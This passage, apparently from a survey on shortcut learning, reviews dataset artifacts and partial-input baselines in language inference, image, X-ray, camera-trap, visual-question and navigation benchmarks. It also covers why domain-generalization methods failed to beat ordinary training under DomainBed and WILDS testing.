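People mostly judged the template sentences correctly, even though the sentences are a bit odd. Three linguists scored 97%, and 95 crowd workers scored 76%. The crowd workers' mistakes fell evenly on both kinds of pair, unlike the models' mistakes. The models were also mostly capable of learning the distinction, since they did well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar sentences to their training data.

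A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect these word-overlap rules, because its input is "The doctor paid the actor" whether or not those words also appear in the premise. Similarly, a baseline given only the user's request from agent data would miss a cue that depends on the combination of request and tool call.

### Sentences by new writers

If the cues come from writers' habits, testing a model on examples from new writers should expose them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran this test in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Their test is the closest parallel with human writers to testing a guard on scenarios from a generator not used in its training.

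The first test was whether a model could identify who wrote an example. BERT learned to identify the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA from their questions, with F1 scores between .76 and .91. It also identified the top writer of OpenBookQA, who had produced 24% of that dataset, with an F1 of .80. On MultiNLI, where the work was spread more evenly among writers, its scores stayed below .50.

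Then, for each dataset, they held out five groups of five less prolific writers. For each group, they trained BERT on everyone else's examples and compared its accuracy on the group with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Writers | Change in accuracy on five groups of unseen writers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | −12 to −23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | −10 to +7 points |
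| MultiNLI | 380 | −5 to +3 points |

The OpenBookQA results show a large drop for all five groups, although the groups were tiny (the smallest had about 44 questions). The CommonsenseQA results are too noisy to show a general drop.

A drop in accuracy might also mean that some people write harder questions. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out each of the top five writers in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, training on a few more of them should make little difference. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been missing something particular to the writer, whether wording or favourite subjects. Accuracy on MultiNLI changed only marginally, and Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and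 many writers made models more robust.

MultiNLI still contains artifacts, since a hypothesis-only model scores about 54% on it, but they come from habits that its writers share. Testing a model on a writer whose examples were left out of training reveals only the habits that differ between writers. MultiNLI's writers all had similar instructions, and if the new writer also tends to use "never" when asked for a false sentence, the test won't expose a model that relies on that word.

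Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, one of the three models in the hard-subset test, on MultiNLI. It scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set, which contains genres absent from training. The hypothesis-only classifier also lost less than two points, because the annotators' shared habits carried over to the new genres. When Williams and colleagues tested the MultiNLI-trained ESIM on SNLI, it scored 60.7%, against 86.7% for a version trained on SNLI. SNLI is built from photo captions, a very different kind of text, so artifacts need not account for much of that gap. Still, a model can score well on a held-out test just because the held-out data came from the same process as the training data. The same can happen with generated data when one generator produces both the training examples and the new topics or tools used for testing.

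Geva and colleagues propose that, in future datasets, no one who writes training examples should also write test examples.

### Current language models

Much stronger models have replaced the ones scored above, but researchers still use the old test sets. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) uses the hard subset of SNLI, and *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses HANS to test models that learn from a few examples in their prompt.

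Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models without training them on the task. They divided MultiNLI into easy and hard examples as Gururangan and colleagues had, using a new hypothesis-only classifier that scored 54.3%. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 93.6% on the easy examples and 87.4% on the hard ones, a gap of 6.2 points. DIIN's gap in 2018 was more than 23 points. The two hard sets are not identical, but that difference cannot explain such a large improvement.

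Current models can still exploit the cues, though. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the sentences, which leaves many examples that a person could not label, and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same on both (43% and 38%), but its results come from only 400 examples of each.

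Models might have seen MultiNLI during training and remembered the answers. To rule this out, the researchers took new premises from recent Wikipedia text and had two other language models write hypotheses for them, sometimes in MultiNLI's style and sometimes with instructions to avoid the known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and 41.9% on those written to avoid the cues.

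| Test | MultiNLI style | Cues avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy, eight models | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| *R* without nouns, eight models | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| *R* with only nouns and verbs, seven models | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the cue-free ones. Leaving only nouns and verbs reversed this result, because it removed cue words such as "not" and "never". The new examples are easy, since the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label, and most had a single volunteer. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which could affect the comparison.

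The top row shows that all eight models can infer the answer when the known cues are absent. The other two rows come from damaged sentences, which leave a model little to use besides the cues. They do not show how much the models use the cues when they can read both sentences in full. A high score on MultiNLI itself could come from inference or from the cues.

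## What did image datasets give away besides the object in the picture?

In SNLI, the habits of people writing sentences to fit a label gave away the answers. Photographs aren't written to fit a label, but people still decide where to look for them, which ones to keep and how to store them. A model can learn to recognise the results of these choices, and sometimes those results also predict the label.

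### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced dataset classification, which measures how distinctive a dataset is by training a model to identify which dataset a picture comes from. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 popular image collections and tested it on new pictures. It identified the right collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

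Part of this is unsurprising, because some of the datasets specialised in street scenes and others in single objects. So Torralba and Efros cut out just the cars from five of the datasets. A classifier still identified which dataset a car came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

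To see whether such differences matter for recognising objects, they trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when pictures with a car rank above pictures without one. A random ranking would score about 5%.

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
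| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 26.7% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% |
| PASCAL | 35.2% | 32.6% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 19.8% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% |

A single row can mislead because some test sets are much easier than others. For instance, a classifier trained on ImageNet to find people did better on the other datasets than on ImageNet. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, since each dataset serves as the outside test equally often. On average, scores fell by about half when classifiers were tested on a new dataset.

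Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including which pictures the collectors chose, how photographers framed them, and what each dataset's labellers counted as a car. They thought researchers had paid least attention to the pictures without the object. When they tested detectors with negative examples from all six datasets instead of one, performance fell by about 20% on three of the datasets. A detector that can distinguish cars from one dataset's non-cars may not be able to distinguish them from everything else. Similarly, a guard model learns what "unsafe" means partly from the safe examples in its training data.

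### What a dataset classifier picks up

A neural network could still tell three later collections apart, even though they were far larger and drew on much more of the web. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with YFCC (100 million photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). After training on a million images from each, the network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

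Liu and He also tried every combination of three datasets out of six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The lowest figure was for a trio that included DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. Memorisation cannot explain the results, because when Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as three datasets, the network could memorise small training sets perfectly but scored about 33%, or chance, on new images.

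People are much worse than neural networks at identifying which dataset an image came from. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy, while a network with only 7,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than a normal one, scored 72.4%.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) examined what information the networks were using. It reduced the same three datasets to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version. If accuracy stays high, the remaining information is enough to identify the dataset.

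| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption, written by a model | 63.8% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Every version carries some signal. YFCC has darker pictures and more outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has more digital graphics. The rows overlap, so they cannot show how much each kind of information contributes separately. For example, a product photographed on a white background has a distinctive outline, colour and caption.

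Zeng and colleagues also trained an image generator on each dataset and repeated the test on the generated images. A classifier correctly identified the training dataset for 77.6% of them, so the generators had reproduced much of what made the datasets recognisable.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these classifiers mostly detect the original size of the image. Researchers resize every picture to a standard size before training, which leaves faint traces of the original size. To test this idea, they made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three classifiers trained on the real datasets assigned 75–83% of these textures to DataComp. Of the textures at 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the classifiers assigned 49–57% to CC.

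Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They described each picture using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and used an algorithm to sort the pictures into three clusters without information about which dataset each came from. The best matching of clusters to datasets assigned 47.0% of the pictures correctly. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated how much the datasets differ in content.

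The textures are good evidence that classifiers respond to image size. The clustering result is weaker evidence that the datasets differ little in content. Clustering finds the largest divisions among pictures, perhaps between people and landscapes, so it could miss smaller but consistent differences between datasets. A simple classifier given the same DINOv2 features and the dataset labels scored 66.9%. Image size may account for some of that accuracy, because Saleknia and Sabokrou found traces of it in the features. But size can hardly explain why Zeng and colleagues' classifier scored 63.8% from captions, which contain no pixels. Most likely, the datasets differ in content, and traces of processing make them even easier to tell apart.

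### When the source predicts the answer

In the pneumonia example from Geirhos and colleagues, the source of an X-ray also predicted the label. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the original experiments, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana.

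A neural network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Metal tokens on the scans helped, but even without them, most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source. Pneumonia was also far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of X-rays) than in the NIH data (1.2%). The researchers attributed this to sicker patients and a looser standard for labelling an X-ray as positive.

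Because of these rates, a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one can score well. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule orders them correctly about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In another 25% of cases, both come from the same place, and these ties count half. This gives an AUC of about .86, in line with the .861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

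Their network, trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUC of .931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems combined. On Mount Sinai's alone it was .805, and on NIH's alone it was .733. Knowing the hospital system doesn't help rank patients within a single system, so much of the combined score must have come from telling the two systems apart. On X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training data for this network, the AUC was .815.

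Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They made five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
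| 9.9% | 0.1% | .899 | .641 |
| 9% | 1% | .860 | .650 |
| 5% | 5% | .739 | .732 |
| 1% | 9% | .807 | .703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | .849 | .683 |

The more the source predicted the disease, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals and the worse they tended to do in Indiana, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia. In the middle row, the network did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, even though the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH were presumably just as easy to tell apart as in the other rows.

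High accuracy at dataset classification, like a high hypothesis-only score, therefore shows that a shortcut is possible but not that a model uses it. A model has little to gain from learning to recognize the source unless the source predicts the label. When it does, comparing the model's pooled score with its score within each source can help show whether the model relies on the source.

### Places and backgrounds

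The background of a picture can also give away what the object is. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, give the example of a commercial image tagger that recognised cows in a pasture but missed cows on a beach. For a controlled test, they used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals. The background at each camera hardly changes, and each place has its own mix of species, so a model could learn which species to expect against each background.

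"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained a network on camera-trap pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It then tested the network on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cut out | 8.1% | 19.6% |

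The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so that probably doesn't explain the increase. Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and more than halved both error rates. The error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting, viewing angle and camera type also differ between locations, and they affect the animal's own pixels. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the dataset, combining it with pictures from the African savanna to test wildlife recognition across regions.

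Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured the effect of backgrounds by swapping them. They sorted ImageNet photos into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle. Models they trained on backgrounds alone scored around 40–50% on pictures with the object present, compared with 11% for guessing. They then cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture, either from the same class or from a random one. Cutting and pasting damages both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the models relied on the background's class.

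Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6–14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet and by 13–22 points for models trained only on the nine classes, but every model still scored above 50%. A model that used only the background would have fallen to about 11%, so these models relied mainly on the object.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would mislead the model, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made it predict the background's class instead of the object's. Ordinary photos will rarely have such a background, but an attacker who can choose the background could use one deliberately. More accurate models generally lost less accuracy when the background changed, although they were also better at classifying images from the background alone.

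### Answering without looking

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. The obvious partial-input baseline gives the model only the question. Researchers ran this baseline on the first large dataset of this kind in 2015, and they still find that it scores high on current benchmarks.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail, and GPT-5.1 did worse when told that there was no image and it should guess. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared and scored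 over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

The 70–80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, models averaged about 72.7% with the images and 51.5% without them, so they kept 71% of their accuracy. But guessing gives 25.9%, and they kept only 55% of their accuracy *above* that level, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to need a picture.

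A model can answer a question about an image without seeing it, either because it knows about the world or because the benchmark's answers follow a pattern. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored every question. Any improvement over the same model before this training comes from patterns in the benchmark.

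On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, the score rose from 24.7% to 42.7% after training. Its questions come from templates, and the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training made almost no difference (34.2% to 33.6%). Yet GPT-4o, a stronger model, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably because it knew the subjects.

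Brown and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different rooms. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model could have made nearly all of the first gain without using the video, so that gain alone doesn't show that it became much better at judging space.

The way people construct one of the classes can also reveal the label. Some benchmarks test whether a model notices that a question is impossible to answer from the picture. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained simple classifiers on only the question or only the picture from several of these benchmarks. In two parts of a benchmark called MM-UPD, classifiers using only the question text reached AUCs of 100% and 99.8%, because the benchmark's makers had created the impossible questions by deleting answer options or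 using stock phrases. In part of another benchmark, a classifier using only the picture reached an AUC of 100%, because the makers had masked pieces of the pictures. A developer who makes harmful scenarios by editing harmless ones could reveal the label in the same way.

Some new benchmarks do much better on this test. *From Knowing to Abstaining* introduces a dataset on which neither half beats guessing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the pictures or videos. It passed 67 of them at least once but only 4 every time, mostly by guessing at questions with two possible answers. Results can also vary within a benchmark. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), scores on some tasks barely changed without images, while others fell by up to 60 points. On a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, one model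 scored 100% without images.

### Agents with the camera off

Agents that move through a simulated building can take shortcuts in their actions as well as in their answers. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested this on Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. They trained versions of a published agent that lacked the camera images, the directions, or both. Every version still received its own previous action and the set of possible moves.

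They trained each version in two ways. In one, the agent saw only the correct route, whatever it chose to do. In the other, it followed its own choices and learned the best next step from wherever it ended up. These are the success rates in homes that were not in the training data:

| Agent | Saw only correct routes | Followed its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and directions | 19.6% | 21.8% |
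| Directions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Camera only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

A hand-written rule that picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward succeeds 16.3% of the time. With the first kind of training, the blind agent beat the full one. Even the agent with neither input, which could learn habits such as not turning left immediately after turning right or stopping after a typical number of steps, beat the hand-written rule. With the second kind of training, the full agent was clearly ahead. The blind agent's win therefore reflects how Thomason and colleagues trained the full agent as much as it reflects the benchmark, especially since none of these agents succeeded even a quarter of the time.

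Removing the directions can also make little difference. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020), which let agents move more freely through such buildings, the full agent reached its goal in 20% of trials, and an agent that never received the directions reached it in 17%, apparently because the routes resembled one another.

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to find the car before answering. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand et al., 2018) tested a method that answers without seeing the house. It looks up the same question, or the most similar one, in the training data and gives that question's most common answer. This method was right 48.5% of the time, while always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset scored 17.2%. Four published agents scored 39–44% when they started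 50 steps from the object. Two of the four beat the lookup, but only when they started 10 steps away.

The lookup worked because only 6 of the 933 test questions were missing from the training data, and because the answers were lopsided. For example, Thomason and colleagues found that half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were grey. They found no such weakness in another dataset, IQUAD, whose makers had randomised the arrangement of objects. On IQUAD, a model given only the question scored 41.7%, the same as the simple baseline, while the full model scored 88.3% in unfamiliar rooms.

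In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) responded to the blindfold result by arguing that answer accuracy is not enough. They proposed also scoring how much closer the agent gets to the object, which would expose an agent that correctly answers "grey" without going near the bathtub.

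## Why did the gains of domain-generalization methods disappear under equal testing?

Networks that detect pneumonia or identify wildlife have done worse at hospitals and camera locations that supplied no training data. One remedy is to train on data from several places and push the model to rely on what they have in common. Researchers had published more than thirty such methods by 2020. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training under identical conditions, and none beat ordinary training by as much as one percentage point on average.

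### What the methods try to do

In domain generalization, a developer has labelled examples from several domains and must build a model for a domain that supplied none. (In the easier problem of domain adaptation, the developer also gets unlabelled examples from the new domain.) Write $R_d(f)$ for the average loss, a measure of error, of a model $f$ on the $n_d$ training examples from domain $d$:

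$$R_d(f) = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\big(f(x_i^d),\, y_i^d\big)$$

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). With $M$ domains of equal size, it looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\text{ERM:}\quad \min_f\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M} R_d(f)$$

This amounts to pooling all the examples and ignoring where each one came from.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty for differences between domains. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer chooses a label from them. CORAL compares the mean $\mu_d$ and the covariance $C_d$ of these features across domains:

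$$\text{CORAL:}\quad \min_f\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M} R_d(f) + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\rVert^2 + \lVert C_d-C_{d'}\rVert^2\Big)$$

The developer sets the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. If X-rays from two hospitals produce features with the same mean and spread, the last layer has little information for distinguishing the hospitals. The developer hopes that X-rays from a third hospital will produce similar features too.

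Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) instead minimizes the loss on the worst domain:

$$\text{Group DRO:}\quad \min_f\; \max_d\; R_d(f)$$

Group DRO is meant to stop a model from getting a good average while doing badly on a hard domain. Suppose one model has losses of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 at three hospitals, and another has 0.35 at all three. The first model ranks higher under ERM because its average loss is 0.30, but group DRO compares worst losses, so the second ranks higher with 0.35 against 0.70. Which model works better at a fourth hospital depends on which of the three that hospital resembles.

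Another well-known method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain.

All these methods assume that patterns shared by the training domains will also hold in the new one, so they don't filter out a cue that works equally well in every training domain. In MultiNLI, for example, the annotators' habits carried over from one genre to the next, so a penalty on differences between genres would not have removed the cues those habits created.

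### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that published comparisons varied so much in datasets, networks and tuning that nobody could tell which gains came from the methods. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, and ran ERM and the eight other methods on seven image datasets. They held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the held-out domains for models chosen using only data from the training domains.

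| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | Eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.9–98.1% |
| Colored MNIST | How a digit's colour relates to its label | 52.0% | 51.5–52.0% |
| VLCS | Which of four photo datasets | 77.4% | 76.7–78.7% |
| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.7% | 82.8–86.0% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product picture or photo | 67.5% | 65.4–69.0% |
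| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 47.2% | 46.1–49.3% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick doodles | 41.2% | 33.7–41.8% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 65.5–67.2% |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or $\lambda$) for every method and held-out domain. A method can win such a comparison through a lucky draw of hyperparameters, so the researchers repeated the entire study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

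CORAL had the highest average and Group DRO the lowest, but they were only 1.7 points apart. ERM ranked third. Most of Group DRO's deficit came from DomainNet, where it trailed ERM by 7.5 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results they listed for four of the datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspected this was because they used a larger network, randomly cropped the training pictures or changed their colours, and tuned carefully. Some of the progress reported earlier may therefore have come from comparisons with a weak version of ERM. They add that the older methods might improve with the same upgrades, so their result does not refute the earlier papers.

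In the conference version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) extended the comparison to 14 algorithms and 58,000 models. Again no method beat ERM's average by more than a point, and none of the differences in its favour was statistically significant. One of the added methods, RSC, had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points above their ERM, but when they ran it themselves, it did not beat ERM's overall average by more than a point. They also note that most of the methods can imitate ERM, for instance when the search picks a penalty weight $\lambda$ close to zero. That makes a tie less surprising, since the search can reduce the penalty when it doesn't help.

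Under equal testing, domain-generalization methods lost their advantage over ordinary training (ERM), but models could still classify many images from new domains. ERM correctly labelled 85.7% of PACS pictures in styles missing from its training domains. Its accuracy on Terra Incognita was only 47.2%, but the best of the other methods scored just two percentage points higher.

### Choosing a model with the answers in hand

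Every combination of hyperparameters produces a different model, and every training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Developers normally choose among these using held-back examples from the same source as the test data, but in domain generalization they have no examples from that source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing a model.

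For training-domain validation, they held back a fifth of each training domain and picked the model with the best accuracy on those examples. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. For leave-one-domain-out validation, they trained several models with each set of hyperparameters, leaving out a different training domain each time, and averaged the models' accuracies on the omitted domains. They then retrained on all the training domains with the hyperparameters that had the best average. This assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from one larger population of domains.

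Under test-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked the model that did best on held-back examples from the test domain. They do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and a developer with no labelled data from the new domain could not do it. They included it for comparison, and evaluated only the final checkpoint, once, for each of the 20 hyperparameter combinations.

| Selection rule | ERM | Best other method | Worst other method |
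|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 65.5% (Group DRO) |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 61.1% (C-DANN) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.2% (DANN) |

MMD, DANN and C-DANN, like CORAL, try to make features look alike across domains. Switching from the first rule to the third alone raised ERM's score by 1.9 points, twice the largest gain any method made over ERM under a single rule. A paper that chose its new method's hyperparameters on the test domain but the baseline's on the training domains could therefore report a gain of about two points for a method that was no better than the baseline.

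In an invented example with an even more extreme result, one developer trains a network with ERM and saves five checkpoints. Another developer adds a penalty with zero weight to ERM, gives the method a new name and repeats the run with the same random seed. This produces the same five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on held-back training-domain data | Accuracy on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
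| 1 | 84% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% |
| 4 | 92% | 70% |
| 5 | 91% | 69% |

The first developer follows the training-domain rule, picks checkpoint 4 and reports 70%. The second looks at results on the test domain, picks checkpoint 3 and reports 74%. The second developer's "new method" appears to be four points better, though both developers trained the same network.

Part of the gain from choosing a model on the test domain may be luck. If 20 equally good models have measured accuracies that vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.7 points above that model's true accuracy. Testing the model on new pictures from the same domain would reveal the overestimate. The rest of the gain may be real, because checkpoint 3 may suit this domain better, but nobody could have known that without labelled pictures from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz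 chose models on one part of the test domain and scored them on another, so their 1.9-point gain should include little luck. When a developer chooses and scores models on the same pictures, the measured gain includes both the luck and any real improvement.

Choosing models on the training domains can also hide a real gain. In two of Colored MNIST's three domains, colour predicts the label in the same direction, and in the third the relation is reversed. IRM is designed to ignore cues that change like this. With training-domain validation, it scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, but with test-domain validation, it scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When the reversed domain is the test, a model that relies on colour scores best on the training domains, so training-domain validation tends to reject the models IRM is meant to find. Its gain on Colored MNIST does not make IRM a good general method, because even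 with test-domain validation it averaged about 1.8 points below ERM on the other six datasets.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much developers gain by using test-domain results to choose a model. On two large datasets, the gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. It shrank by 35–79% when a single model had to serve three test domains, because a choice that improves results on one domain often doesn't help on the others. They also point out that even under DomainBed's rules, a developer can look at test results first and then narrow the range of hyperparameters that the official search will cover.

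The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls benchmarking domain generalization contradictory. Researchers repeatedly test their methods on the same "unseen" domains, so those domains influence which methods researchers keep, even if each paper follows the rules. Choosing a model without using the test domain remains an open problem. For example, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compared ways of picking one of 51 checkpoints in each of 540 DomainBed runs, using only data from the training domains.

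### Hospitals, cameras and online comments

Some of DomainBed's tasks are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz admit that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few cartoons. In *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues gathered domain shifts that occur in practice. On Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. On iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in pictures from new camera traps. The iWildCam score averages the F1 scores for each species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

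| Dataset | ERM, familiar domains | ERM, new domains | CORAL, new | IRM, new | Group DRO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| iWildCam (average F1) | 47.0% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |

ERM's scores dropped sharply in new places, but the domain-generalization methods mostly scored even lower. On Camelyon17, the new-hospital scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across repeated runs, so the ranking of the four methods there is uncertain.

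The drop itself is hard to measure because the new domain may just be more difficult. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting heads of wheat in photographs of fields. If wheat grows more densely in the test countries, a detector will do worse there even if it has trained on pictures from those countries. To control for this, they added some pictures from the test countries to the training data and tested on the same countries. The detector scored 63.3% with these pictures and 49.6% without them, so most of that drop cannot come from difficulty. The Camelyon17 comparison lacks this control, since its two scores come from different hospitals. The control matters less for iWildCam, because Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random.

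The special methods did better on a dataset for recognising toxic online comments. ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average but only 56.0% for the demographic group on which it did worst. Group DRO raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. All the groups appear in the training data, which is the situation Group DRO was designed for. CORAL and IRM also improved on ERM, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to sampling the minority group more often during training.

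To choose models, WILDS set aside a third group of domains, such as cameras used for neither training nor testing. This worked at least as well as validating on the training domains, whereas in DomainBed, validating on held-out domains had worked less well. The number of domains may explain the difference. iWildCam has more than 200 training cameras, while PACS has four styles, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only two for training.

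Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, offer an explanation for why the penalties fail. Error on new domains is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{error on new domains} = \text{error on familiar domains} + \text{gap}$$

A penalty can shrink the gap between a model's error rates on familiar and new domains and still raise its error rate on new ones. Suppose ERM has an error rate of 10% on familiar domains and 25% on new ones, while a penalized model has 20% and 30%. The penalized model's gap is 10 points instead of 15, but it makes more errors on both kinds of domain. Sener and Koltun found this pattern in the *WILDS* results. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems, yet ERM scored higher on new domains on seven of the nine.

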